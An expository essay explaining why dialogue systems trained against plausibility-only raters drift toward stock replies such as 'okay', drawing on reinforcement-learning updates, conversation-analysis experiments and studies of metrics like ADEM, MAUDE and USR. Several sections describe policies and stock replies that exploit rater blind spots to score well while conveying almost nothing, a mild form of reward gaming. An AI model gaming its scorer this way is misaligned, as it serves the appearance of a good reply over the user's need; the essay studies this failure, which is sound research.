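# Why context-independent replies are a low-risk optimum under plausibility-based raters

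## The argument and the terms it uses

A context-independent reply is one that stays the same, or nearly the same, whatever came before it in a conversation. Examples include "Okay", "I see" and "That makes sense". These are also acknowledgements, short replies that show receipt or agreement and add no content. Chatbots have a reputation for relying on replies of this kind, and one explanation is the way they are scored in training. If developers train a system on scores that depend only on whether a reply is fluent and coherent, an acknowledgement will rarely lose points, and the system may end up giving little else. This explanation needs an argument because it combines four claims, some of which could be true without the others.

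Suppose three people are talking to a chatbot. The first, who lives in London, says her sister is moving to Lisbon because her firm is opening an office there. The second thinks the council should close the old bridge to cars because they are too heavy for it. The third says he is going to switch pharmacies because his has lost his prescription twice this month. The chatbot answers each of them "That makes sense." None of them has much reason to object, though the third might have hoped for more sympathy. A better reply to the first speaker would be "She'll be on the same clock as you, so evening calls will still work." This reply is specific, meaning closely tied to its context, and it would confuse the other two speakers, who wouldn't know who "she" was.

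### Policy, rater and reward

The context is the conversation so far. The model in training is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the context and the action is the whole reply, so the policy assigns a probability to every possible reply in every context. After the news about Lisbon, for instance, it might give "That makes sense" a probability of two per cent and the remark about evening calls a tiny fraction of one per cent.

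The rater is whatever scores a reply in its context. It can be a person, but more often it is a model standing in for people: a metric trained to match human judgements, a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies, or a language model instructed to judge replies. When developers use the rater's score to train the policy, the score becomes the reward.

Training is a loop. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, set it out in its plainest form: draw a context from a pool, let the policy generate a reply, score the reply, adjust the policy in the light of the score, and go round again with another context. The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible. Writing c for the context, y for the reply, R(c, y) for the reward and π(y | c) for the probability that the policy gives to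 y in c, each adjustment moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

(R(c, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | c).

The second factor is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes this reply more probable in this context. The first factor determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The baseline b is typically an average of recent scores. The update makes a reply more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below.

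One common baseline, which Lambert describes, is the average score of the other replies sampled for the same context. Say the policy produces four replies to the news about Lisbon, and the rater gives 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. Two of the four are "That makes sense", one is the remark about evening calls, and one is a muddle that puts Lisbon in Italy. The first three score 1 and the muddle scores 0. For each accepted reply, the other three average 2/3, so it gets a push of +1/3. For the muddle, the others average 1, so it gets a push of −1. Each sample of "That makes sense" gets the same push as the remark about evening calls, because the push depends only on the scores. "That makes sense" was sampled twice, so it gets that push twice.

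Developers usually start this loop with a language model that already writes fluent text. They often subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The policy therefore starts with the original model's tendencies, including some tendency to say "okay", and the penalty slows any departure from them.

### Plausibility and informativeness

A reply is plausible if it is fluent, coherent, and something a sensible person could say at that point in the conversation. It is informative if it tells the listener something. The philosopher Paul Grice made informativeness a separate norm of conversation in 1975, calling it the maxim of Quantity. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) treats bland chatbot replies as violations of that maxim specifically. "That makes sense" and "She'll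 be on the same clock as you" are both plausible replies to the news about Lisbon, but the first tells the speaker almost nothing, while the second tells her something she may not have thought of.

Designers who write their own rewards can score coherence separately from other qualities of a reply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) built a reward from three weighted parts. Half the weight went to coherence with the preceding turns. A quarter went to information flow, which falls when a speaker's successive turns resemble each other, and a quarter to how easily the other speaker could answer without a stock dull phrase. They needed the last two parts because a coherent reply can still score badly on both.

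Among studies with human raters, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) most clearly separates making sense from being specific. Crowd workers judged whether each reply from Meena, a chatbot built at Google, made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. In the paper's example, a speaker says "I love tennis". The reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply that agrees and mentions Roger Federer meets both criteria.

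A rater who asked only the first question would be close to the plausibility-based rater that the argument requires. A plausibility-based rater scores a reply on whether it is fluent and coherent in context, not on how much it tells the listener. The match is imperfect because Adiwardana and colleagues also told their workers to reject factual errors, and a reply can be fluent, coherent and false.

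Specificity is also an imperfect proxy for informativeness. In one sample conversation in the Meena paper, a speaker guesses that the other must be a fan of *Game of Thrones*, and the older chatbot Cleverbot answers "No." The workers marked this reply as sensible but not specific, which is fair, since "No" could follow many other guesses. Yet it tells the speaker what they wanted to know. An acknowledgement is a poor reply because it fits nearly everywhere and also conveys almost nothing, but a reply can have the first property without the second.

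An unspecific reply such as "okay" is sometimes appropriate, because conversation would be tiring if every turn had to be specific. Adiwardana and colleagues found that in free conversation between people, 97 per cent of turns made sense but only 75 per cent were specific. Unspecific replies become a concern when a system gives them almost every time.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument can be put in four steps.

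1. The reply fits almost everywhere. Its acceptance rate, the share of contexts in which the rater accepts it, is close to one.
2. The rater checks only plausibility, so a reply gains nothing by telling the listener more.
3. The reply therefore carries little risk of a low score, and less than a specific reply, which may turn out not to fit.
4. Training finds it: a policy that starts out with varied replies and learns from this rater moves towards the acknowledgement and stays there.

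The first two premises imply that an acknowledgement rarely scores badly, but not that a specific reply scores worse, so the "therefore" in the third premise needs another assumption. A policy that never confused contexts or got a fact wrong would make the remark about evening calls only to the woman with the sister, and a plausibility-based rater would accept the remark every time. The acknowledgement would then at best tie. It scores higher only if the policy is sometimes wrong about what fits, and the size of its advantage depends on whether one compares worst-case or average scores.

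The third premise is about which reply is the better bet under a given rater, while the fourth is about what a particular training procedure does in practice. Training could miss a safe reply because the policy rarely produces it or because another reply scores higher. The argument needs all four premises, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others, so each needs its own test, in the order above.

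### Where the idea comes from

People complained about bland chatbots before anyone explained the blandness in terms of raters. In 2015 several groups trained neural networks on large collections of film subtitles or Twitter exchanges. Given one turn, the networks produced the next, and training maximized the probability of the recorded next turn. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, noticed that their system's replies tended to be commonplace but were often acceptable in context, while longer replies were apt to contradict themselves or wander off topic, which suggests a trade-off between safety and content. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, found their chatbot's answers short and sometimes unsatisfying. They pointed out that predicting the next turn is a poor proxy for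 the purpose of conversation, which has more to do with exchanging information.

Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, believed they were the first to discuss the problem of generic replies in detail. When they took their model's single most probable reply, it was generic in the majority of cases, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". When they sampled replies from the same model in proportion to their probability, the problem disappeared and the replies contained many words specific to the topic. The blandness therefore came from taking the most probable reply, since the model could also produce more specific ones. Reinforcement learning is potentially more serious because it changes the probabilities themselves.

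The best-known illustration comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They asked a network trained on film subtitles what it was doing, what its name was and how old it was, and "I don't know" ranked first all three times. As a reply to the name question, it had an average log-likelihood of −0.91, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert" (closer to zero is more probable). They attributed this partly to frequency, since 0.45 per cent of the sentences in their training data contained the phrase, a large share for such a varied collection. The following year, Li, Monroe and colleagues added a second cause, that such replies are compatible with a wide range of contexts. This is an early form of the first premise.

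*Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account of why this kind of training favours such replies. A sentence largely determines the words of its translation, whereas a remark in conversation has many good answers with few words in common, mostly ordinary ones. A network that spreads probability over all those answers will therefore favour the ordinary words. The effect depends on how the network is trained. Khayrallah and Sedoc found that reasonable baseline models preferred "I don't know" to the recorded reply most of the time, and that better training settings could bring this below 5 per cent.

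These accounts attribute the blandness to imitation and involve no rater. They support the first premise but have little bearing on the other three. Li, Monroe and colleagues used reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2016, to reward the informativeness that imitation had failed to produce.

The version of the argument that attributes vague replies to the scoring appears in the 2020 paper on Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that if sensibleness were the only objective, replies could turn out vague, since vagueness is "a safe strategy to avoid being penalised for not making sense". They gave the examples of customer-service bots that apologise whenever a question falls outside their domain and Turing test entrants who stay vague on purpose to escape detection, and they supported the point with a trivial bot that gave only stock replies. This was a reason they added the second question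 to their evaluation. Meena itself learned by predicting the next word, so nobody had yet tested whether training a chatbot on sensibleness scores would make it vague. Deriu and colleagues came closer to that test two years later, when they used trained metrics as the reward and often got a policy that gave one fixed reply to everything.

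## Why an acknowledgement fits after almost any turn

Conversation analysts, who work from detailed transcripts of recorded conversations between people, were studying words like "uh huh" long before neural chatbots existed. Their work suggests that an acknowledgement has to suit the kind of turn it follows, such as a story, an opinion or a question, but hardly has to suit that turn's content.

### What "uh huh" and "that makes sense" do

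In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff examined "uh huh" and other short responses that listeners make between a speaker's sentences, many of which he called continuers. As Goodwin (1986) summarised the idea in *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments*, a listener who says "uh huh" shows that they take the speaker to be in the middle of something longer. The listener also passes up the chance to say something more substantial or ask about whatever was unclear. None of this depends on the subject, so "uh huh" works the same way in the middle of a story about a lost prescription as it does in the middle of directions to the station.

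A listener can mishear or misunderstand any turn, so "Sorry?" and "What do you mean?" are context-independent replies too. They arguably fit even more widely than "okay", since they can follow a question as well as a statement. But they quickly become less acceptable when repeated, and they suggest that something has gone wrong. In *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?*, pairs of people took turns describing shapes for each other to identify, over 72 trials. They succeeded less often on trials in which one of them had to ask for clarification.

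A listener can always ask for clarification, so one who doesn't ask implies that they have understood. Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer's 1989 paper "Contributing to Discourse" ranks the ways listeners give evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest. Acknowledgements come in the middle, above continued attention but below a paraphrase or a word-for-word repetition. Someone who says "okay" claims to have understood without proving it, and someone who has understood nothing can say it just as easily.

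"That makes sense" goes further than "uh huh" because it also agrees. When one speaker evaluates something, the next can evaluate it too, and so agree or disagree. Ogden and Wright (2013), in *The Power of Language*, give the example of a student who says of a classmate that she's really nice, isn't she. Pomerantz (1984), in *Agreeing and disagreeing with assessments*, studied when agreement is the preferred response. "Preferred" here describes how people respond more than what they want. They usually agree at once and in plain words, but tend to delay a disagreement, soften it, or start it with "well". Similarly, Harvey Sacks, in a lecture published in 1987, noticed that people often word questions so that one answer is expected, and that the answers tend to lean that way. A reply that agrees therefore goes smoothly after most opinions.

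### Acknowledging without following

Researchers can measure how often people acknowledge a speaker and how little they need to understand to do it. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) filmed 63 pairs of strangers in which one person told the other about a close call, such as a skiing accident. They classified the listeners' responses as generic or specific. Generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", would suit many different stories, while specific responses, such as a wince or a phrase that completes the speaker's sentence, belong to one moment in one story. Two analysts who did not know the hypotheses agreed on 95 per cent of the classifications in the first experiment.

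In the first minute of a story, attentive listeners made an average of 13.3 generic responses and 3.8 specific ones, so more than three quarters of their responses would have fitted many other stories. That share is not a fair estimate of how often a chatbot should say "okay", because the listeners responded while the speaker was still talking, often with silent nods, whereas a typed "okay" takes up the chatbot's whole turn.

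The second experiment separated hearing the words from following the story. Twelve listeners had to be ready to summarise the story. Another twelve had to count the words beginning with t, pressing a button under the table at each one. The counting made them listen closely to the words but left little attention for the meaning. Specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08, while generic responses fell only to about 80 per cent of the normal rate. In the first experiment, some listeners had tried to work out the number of days until Christmas while the other person talked, and Bavelas and colleagues judged that their generic responses were still well timed and appropriate.

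People can evidently acknowledge a story in the right places without following it. The order of the responses also suggests this. Generic responses began as soon as the story did, while specific ones came later on average, once the listener knew enough to make them. Bavelas and colleagues warn against treating generic responses as a sign of inattention, since the attentive listeners gave the most. The warning is fair, and the same fact makes it hard for the speaker to tell from generic responses whether a listener is following.

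### How the other person supplies the coherence

An acknowledgement is also easier to fit in because the other person works to make sense of it. In *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, a paper written in 1959, Garfinkel (2019) described an experiment now better known from his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. Ten undergraduates believed they were taking part in research into new ways of giving advice about personal problems. Each described a problem and then put at least ten questions over an intercom to a counsellor in the next room, who would answer only yes or no. The counsellor was really an experimenter, and the answers had been chosen in advance using a table of random numbers, half of them yes and half no. After each answer, the student unplugged the connection and recorded his thoughts about the answer.

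All the students got through the questions without difficulty and could report the advice they had received. One was failing in physics. He was told that he could get a physics degree and improve his study habits. A few questions later he was told that he couldn't develop good enough habits, wouldn't get the degree and ought to leave university. He didn't mention any contradiction in his closing comments. He had gathered that his habits would never improve as much as he would like, and he said he had felt all along that he didn't need a degree for inventing, the work he wanted to do.

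When students noticed a conflict between answers, they explained it by supposing that the adviser had learned more in the meantime or changed his mind, or that the question had been a poor one. They also credited him with thoughts that had come from their own questions. The physics student asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, heard "no", and reported being told not to come to school and study. Some students suspected a trick, but Garfinkel found that their suspicions were unlikely to last if the answers agreed with what they already thought.

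This was a demonstration with ten people and no comparison group, and the students had good reason to trust a counsellor. It also depended on the students' agreement to ask only yes-or-no questions, which ensured that every answer was the right kind of reply, whatever its content. When the counsellor seemed to recommend the library, the physics student wondered aloud which library, but the microphone was unplugged. If he had asked the counsellor, "My answer is no" would have been useless.

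More recently, Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, had pairs of students chat by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times during the chat, the software connected each student for 30 seconds to someone from another pair, who was discussing a different cartoon of different people. Twenty students looked for differences in colour between their two copies of the cartoon. Another twenty discussed which of the people they would most and least like to spend a day with. Afterwards the researchers told the students that half of all participants had received messages meant for someone else, and offered each student $3 for correctly guessing whether they were in that half.

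All forty had received such messages. Galantucci and Roberts set aside six whose guesses contradicted everything else they said about the conversation, and 13 of the remaining 34 guessed that nothing had been crossed. When the researchers also removed cases in which the crossing might not have been obvious, 8 of 26 still missed it. Depending on the task and the exclusions, 27 to 42 per cent missed it. The true share may be higher, because some correct answers were probably guesses. In a control group of twenty whose conversations were never crossed, six thought theirs had been.

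Crossed conversations vary in how strange they look, so Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, wrote the stray messages themselves. Each student in a chat about six pictured celebrities received one false message in place of a real one. Half got a message that referred to someone who wasn't in the picture, such as Oprah Winfrey, as one of the six, and the rest got one implying that their partner, whom they had just met, was of the opposite sex. Of the 68 students whose answers the researchers considered reliable, 26 noticed nothing.

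The same researchers then tried it face to face in *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (2016). Thirty students each talked with a partner working for the experimenters, who said clearly, during a silence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." A minute or so later, 20 of the 30 said they had heard no nonsensical sentence. Of the 10 who said they had, only one could pick it out of a list. Some of the 20 may have noticed the sentence and forgotten it, or let it pass out of politeness and thought no more of it. Either way, it had not disrupted the conversation enough for them to report it.

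If messages from someone else's conversation get past about a third of people, "okay" should get past many more, because it contradicts nothing. But raters are likely to be stricter than the people in these conversations. When Galantucci and Roberts gave transcripts to four judges and asked which conversations had been crossed, the judges missed only one of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first task and four of the 20 from the second. A person paid to score a chatbot's replies is, like the judges, reading to find faults, and will catch what someone busy chatting overlooks. People also become more alert when a task depends on understanding. In the shapes study, those who had to identify a shape from a description were less confident on the trials where communication had failed.

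### A bot with two replies

Evidence about raters has to come from a test in which people scored stock replies, such as the one Adiwardana and colleagues ran on GenericBot, a trivial chatbot they built to support their point about vagueness. GenericBot answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They ran it on the same fixed set of 1,477 conversational contexts that they used for other chatbots. Of these contexts, 315 had one turn, 500 had two and 662 had three. In tests of this type, five crowd workers labelled each reply.

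GenericBot had only two replies, yet the workers judged 70 per cent of its responses sensible. The figure was 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot with 762 million parameters trained on real conversations. On the follow-up question about specificity, none of GenericBot's responses counted as specific, against 39 per cent of DialoGPT's. A rater who asked only whether responses made sense would therefore have ranked GenericBot above DialoGPT.

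GenericBot does use one fact about the context, though, which is whether the last turn was a question. Each of its replies only has to survive among turns of one type. If q is the share of contexts that end in a question, its overall acceptance rate is

q × A("I don't know" after a question) + (1 − q) × A("ok" after a statement),

where A stands for the acceptance rate of each reply among turns of that type. Suppose, purely for illustration, that workers accept "ok" after 90 per cent of statements and "I don't know" after 60 per cent of questions. If two thirds of the contexts end in questions, the total comes to 70 per cent. If only one third do, the total rises to 80 per cent, although neither reply has got any better. An acceptance rate thus belongs to a reply together with a particular mix of contexts. The mix in this test was probably a hard one for GenericBot. It included questions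 that people had put to earlier chatbots, some of them from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, and personal questions such as whether the chatbot likes cats. "I don't know" is an odd thing to say about whether you like cats.

Even so, 70 per cent is well below the acceptance rate close to one that the argument's first premise requires. The stock reply failed in about 440 contexts, and human turns in free conversation scored far higher, at 97 per cent. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since workers who rated Meena's replies agreed on sensibleness only about 76 per cent of the time. Much of GenericBot's lead over DialoGPT also comes from how often DialoGPT's replies made no sense. The result supports a weaker premise, that a stock reply matched to the type of turn passes in most contexts. A single reply used for everything would presumably do worse, because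 "ok" doesn't answer a question.

### Where acknowledgements fail

An acknowledgement like "okay" shows only that the listener has heard the speaker, so it fails when the speaker has asked for more than that. The table lists the main cases, each with another stock reply that raters might find plausible.

| The turn | Example | The trouble with "Okay" | A stock reply that might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
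| A question asking for a fact | "What time does the pharmacy close?" | It gives no answer | "I'm not sure" |
| A choice between options | "Should I take the bus or the train?" | It chooses neither | "Either could work" |
| A request for action | "Can you send me the address?" | It makes a promise | "I'm afraid I can't do that" |
| Grave news | "My father died this morning." | It sounds callous | "I'm so sorry" |
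| Self-criticism | "I was an idiot to trust him." | It agrees with the criticism | "Don't be so hard on yourself" |

"Okay" is a perfectly good reply to a request for an address, and a rater who sees only that exchange should accept it. The failure comes later, when no address arrives, so the rater doesn't see it. Pomerantz treats self-criticism as an exception to the preference for agreement. The listener is expected to disagree, so replying "that makes sense" is an insult.

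The last column shows that each type of turn where "okay" fails has its own stock reply, which requires little knowledge of the particular conversation, so these failures are unlikely to rule out empty replies. A policy that could recognise half a dozen types of turn would probably be accepted more often than GenericBot while telling people hardly anything more. Its replies would vary with the context but depend on very little of it.

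Repetition is a different sort of failure because no single turn causes it. Each "okay" in a series may be an acceptable reply, but by the fifth the other person will wonder whether anyone is reading. GenericBot's test could not expose this because its contexts were written beforehand and were at most three turns long, so they never included the bot's own earlier replies.

Repeated generic responses also affect what the other person says. Tolins and Fox Tree (2014), in *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development*, found that storytellers tend to move on to a new event after a generic response such as "uh huh", and to expand on what they have already said after a specific one. Someone who gets only "okay" may therefore never go into detail.

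Bavelas and colleagues found that the stories also got worse when listeners were distracted. In their first experiment, raters who could see only the storyteller rated the storytelling on a five-point scale. Stories told to attentive listeners averaged 3.1, and stories told to listeners who were calculating dates averaged 2.2, although the plots were equally promising. In the second experiment, the storytellers didn't know what their listeners had been told to do. The researchers counted up to three faults in how each story ended, such as an abrupt stop, a choppy delivery or a needless explanation of why the danger had been real. Stories averaged 0.4 faults with a listener who was following and 2.25 with one who was counting words.

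One skilled storyteller in the word-counting group, a former logger, described running from a falling tree that clipped his foot. At the climax, his listener nodded slightly and smiled. The logger explained again that there had been no escape route, remarked on how much fun the job was, and trailed off.

Bavelas and colleagues think the missing specific responses were part of the reason, but they couldn't show it statistically, because a dull response weakens the story, which in turn draws duller responses. The counting task also changed more than the number of winces and gasps, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of generic replies. If this explanation is right, a rater who scores replies one at a time will have trouble detecting the harm, because it appears in what the other person says next.

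## What plausibility-based raters measure and what they miss

The argument's second premise is that the rater checks only whether a reply is plausible, but few raters in use fit that description exactly. Some judge every reply against a fixed standard, such as making sense, and "okay" usually meets it. Others score a reply by comparing it with alternatives, and they tend to place "okay" in the middle or lower. This difference matters more to the argument than whether the rater is a person or a machine.

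### Human coherence labels

The simplest rater is a person who reads the conversation and answers a question about the reply, so the rating depends a lot on the question. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had three dialogue researchers rate each reply from 1 to 3 on whether it was something a person would naturally say, whether it was a valid continuation of the conversation, and whether it was dull or interesting. The researchers also gave each reply an overall score out of 5. They were instructed not to let one score influence another, so they could give a dull reply full marks for naturalness.

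Some of the replies came from three neural chatbots trained on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing invented characters. For naturalness, the chatbots averaged between 2.63 and 2.70, not far below the 2.89 for the original human replies. For overall quality, they averaged between 2.98 and 3.47, against 4.36 for the human replies. A developer who looked only at naturalness would have seen little room for improvement. The gap between chatbots and people was wider on the question about valid continuations than for naturalness, with averages of 2.02 to 2.49 for the chatbots and 2.82 for the human replies.

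Neither question gives an annotator much reason to mark down "okay" after a statement. The overall score is different, because annotators generally expected a good reply to be interesting as well as natural and in context. A formula that combined the separate scores reproduced the overall score almost perfectly (correlation 0.97). A person who judges overall quality is therefore not a plausibility-based rater, and would probably be harder on stock replies than the workers who judged only whether GenericBot's replies made sense.

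### Metrics fitted to human scores

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers have trained models to predict the scores that people would give. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) described an early example, ADEM, in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. They trained it to predict crowd workers' scores for the appropriateness of Twitter replies, using about 2,900 of their 4,104 scored replies.

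ADEM takes three inputs: the context, the reply to be scored, and a reference reply, which is what a person really said at that point. A neural network turns each into a vector, a list of 50 numbers. Writing c, y and r for the vectors of the context, the reply and the reference, the score is

(cᵀMy + rᵀNy − α) / β.

Training on the human scores determines the matrices M and N, while the constants α and β scale the result to roughly 1 to 5. The first term is large when the reply's vector aligns with the context's, and the second is large when it aligns with the reference's.

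A metric fitted to human scores will also pick up people's biases. Lowe and colleagues wrote that people tend to rate short replies higher because short replies are often more generic, and so more likely to suit the context. This is the argument's first premise applied to raters. They rebalanced the training examples by length so that their metric, ADEM, would not learn to score replies highly just for being short.

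The precaution did not make ADEM reliable. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested it on Twitter conversations whose true replies had an average human rating of 4 or more out of 5. ADEM gave those replies 2.75 on average. When the researchers replaced every true reply with "fantastic! how are you?", the average rose to 3.18.

That result is weaker evidence of a bias toward empty replies than it seems. Two other stock replies scored slightly below the true ones, with 2.65 for "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" and 2.69 for "I will do". ADEM's scores also varied little overall. The true replies with their words in reverse order also averaged 2.75, and the standard deviation of the scores was only about 0.34. Sai and colleagues attributed the clustering to ADEM's formula, which multiplies vectors together. They argued that this kind of formula pushes the replies' vectors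 to point in much the same direction.

The formula also shows how a stock reply can outscore other replies. The score is linear in the context and the reference, so a fixed reply's average score depends only on the average context vector and the average reference vector. A reply that aligns with those two averages will score well on average across the collection, whether or not it suits any particular conversation.

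### Metrics that tell real replies from random ones

A second family of metrics needs no human scores, which are expensive to collect. Instead, a model learns from real conversations to tell whether a reply actually followed a context or was drawn at random from elsewhere. The model's confidence that the reply followed the context becomes the reply's score. Raters trained this way are called contrastive, and the random replies are called negatives.

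An ideal rater of this kind gives a score that one can work out exactly. Suppose the trainer supplies k random replies for every true one. A particular context c and reply y then turn up together as a real pair in proportion to p(c, y), the probability of finding them together in real conversation. They turn up as a random pair in proportion to k·p(c)·p(y), because the random draw ignores the context. If a fraction s of all these appearances are real and the model outputs q, its expected loss under the usual logarithmic penalty is

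−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals s. The ideal score is therefore the share of appearances that are real:

s(c, y) = p(c, y) / (p(c, y) + k·p(c)·p(y)).

Dividing through by p(c)·p(y) gives a simpler form. Let ρ be p(y | c) / p(y), the number of times likelier the reply is in this context than in conversation generally. The score is then

s = ρ / (ρ + k).

The logarithm of ρ is the pointwise mutual information. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger, 2017) uses this result for single words and the text before them. It points out that the analysis holds for any two random variables, which would include contexts and replies.

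If people say a thing equally often whatever came before it, ρ is 1 and the score is 1/(1 + k). This is the share of real pairs in the training data, so the model would output the same score if it were given no text. With one random reply for each true one (k = 1), "okay" scores 0.5. If the remark about evening calls is a thousand times more likely after the news about Lisbon than after a random turn, it scores 0.999 there. If it is a hundred times less likely than usual after the complaint about the pharmacy, it scores 0.01 there. "Okay" scores between the two because the context gives no evidence either way about whether it is the true reply.

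In practice, no reply is completely independent of its context. Even "okay" follows statements more often than questions. To see the effect, suppose people use a reply equally often in every context it fits and never in others. If it fits a fraction a of contexts, then in those contexts ρ is 1/a and the score is 1/(1 + ka), while in all others the score is zero.

| Share of contexts the reply fits | Score where it fits (k = 1) | Score where it fits (k = 9) | Average over all contexts (k = 1) |
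|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70 per cent | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

In any one context, the more widely a fitting reply is used, the lower it scores. The last column shows the opposite trend because it assumes a policy that gives everyone the same reply, and the acknowledgement is the best choice for such a policy. Averaged over contexts, ρ is always 1. Since the score rises ever more slowly as ρ increases, no fixed reply can average more than 1/(1 + k). A context-independent reply reaches that ceiling, but it is still only a neutral reply.

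So an ideal contrastive rater does not treat "okay" as a good reply. A rater that gives it a high score is either applying an absolute standard of acceptability, as people do when they judge whether a reply makes sense, or making an error. Errors are quite possible because the derivation covers only replies that occur in the training conversations. For any other reply, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the score depends on how the network generalises.

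Mehri and Eskenazi used the same reasoning, without the algebra, when they built the automatic metric USR. One of its components is a language model trained to tell true replies from random ones. They expected generic replies to score about 0.5, since such replies turn up in both groups, so they used the component to measure how interesting a reply was. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with people's ratings of interest on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations based on supplied facts. On PersonaChat, the correlation with interest was only 0.26, while the correlation with ratings of whether the reply was a valid continuation was 0.56. A low ρ can mean that a reply doesn't fit, and a middling ρ can mean that it fits nearly everywhere, so a single score mixes fit with specificity.

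An older metric, *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017), follows the idea more loosely. It combines two scores, one for how closely a reply resembles the true reply and one for how well it relates to the turn before. Training for the second score pairs each true reply with one random reply, but requires only that the true one score higher by a set margin. The formula above doesn't apply directly to this training, but the effect on a generic reply is similar, because training raises its score when it appears as the true reply and lowers it when it appears as the random one.

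### How the choice of negatives changes the score

A contrastive rater learns only the ways its negative examples differ from true replies. In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) trained a metric called MAUDE with two kinds of negatives. Some were fluent but out of place, such as a reply taken from another conversation. The rest were true replies with words shuffled, dropped or repeated.

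When MAUDE was trained with both sorts of negative, true replies from PersonaChat scored 0.91 on average and randomly drawn human replies scored 0.62. With only damaged sentences as negatives, the averages were 0.99 and 0.97. That version had learned to recognise broken English but almost nothing about the context, so nearly any fluent sentence scored highly. "That makes sense" would presumably have scored as well as any other reply.

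Damaging a sentence hardly ever produces "that makes sense", so damaged negatives don't count against that reply. With one negative for each true reply, replacing half the random negatives with damaged ones lowers the effective value of k for "that makes sense" from 1 to 1/2 and raises its ideal score from 0.50 to 0.67. A developer who adds damaged sentences to teach the rater grammar will therefore also raise the score of every fluent stock reply. Fluent specific replies gain very little because they already score close to 1 where they fit.

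Most random replies are too easy to reject, as Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020) described in *PONE*. In one of their examples, the true reply says that rain is forecast for a week, and the random one says that many people in history have conquered something. A model can reject the random reply on topic alone, without learning to tell a good reply about the weather from a bad one. Lan and colleagues concluded that the model's boundary between good and bad replies ends up far from the real one, and proposed using harder negatives to fix this.

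Their examples also include a random negative that isn't obviously wrong. The true reply was "My wife is coming to get me", and the randomly drawn one was "Are you serious?", which could follow many remarks but is still treated as a mistake in training. Random sampling most often mislabels replies that fit many contexts, which partly explains the neutral score for "okay". A rater that correctly identified acceptable replies would score "okay" higher.

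Easy negatives may also teach a model to treat shared words as a sign of relevance, because a reply from an unrelated conversation shares few words with the context. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, tested for this by repeating the previous turn, either alone or in front of the human reply. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the metric UniEval failed to score the human reply above the repetition in 76 per cent of cases. Sai and colleagues found the same fault in ADEM, which gave a copy of the context a score of 3.03, higher than the true replies. Unlike "okay", a copy depends on the context, but it tells the listener just as little.

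### Language-model likelihood

A language model can also rate replies without further training. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the reply given the context. USR includes a version of this that hides each word of the reply in turn, has a language model estimate the probability of the hidden word from everything around it, and adds up the logarithms. Mehri and Eskenazi used the result to measure whether a reply was understandable and natural.

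Likelihood treats stock replies much more kindly than a contrastive rater does, and a small rearrangement shows why:

log p(y | c) = log p(y) + log ρ.

An ideal contrastive rater uses only the second term on the right, which measures how closely the reply is tied to the context. Likelihood also includes the first term, which measures how common the reply is in general. Suppose that people say "okay" after 2 per cent of turns, and that the remark about evening calls has a probability of one in a million after the news about Lisbon, which is a thousand times its probability elsewhere. Then "okay" is 20,000 times likelier than the remark, but the remark's ρ is 1,000 times higher. The networks that ranked "I don't know" first in 2015 used likelihood to rank replies.

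Adding up logarithms also favours short replies, because each extra word can only lower the total. Hiding one word at a time probably gives set phrases another advantage. The middle word of "I don't know" is easy to guess from the other two, whereas the remark about Lisbon offers few clues to the word "clock".

Likelihood is therefore the automatic rater that best fits the argument's second premise, but it predicts people's ratings of a reply rather weakly. On Topical-Chat, USR's version had a rank correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of naturalness and 0.31 with their ratings of overall quality. On PersonaChat, its correlation with overall quality was only 0.08.

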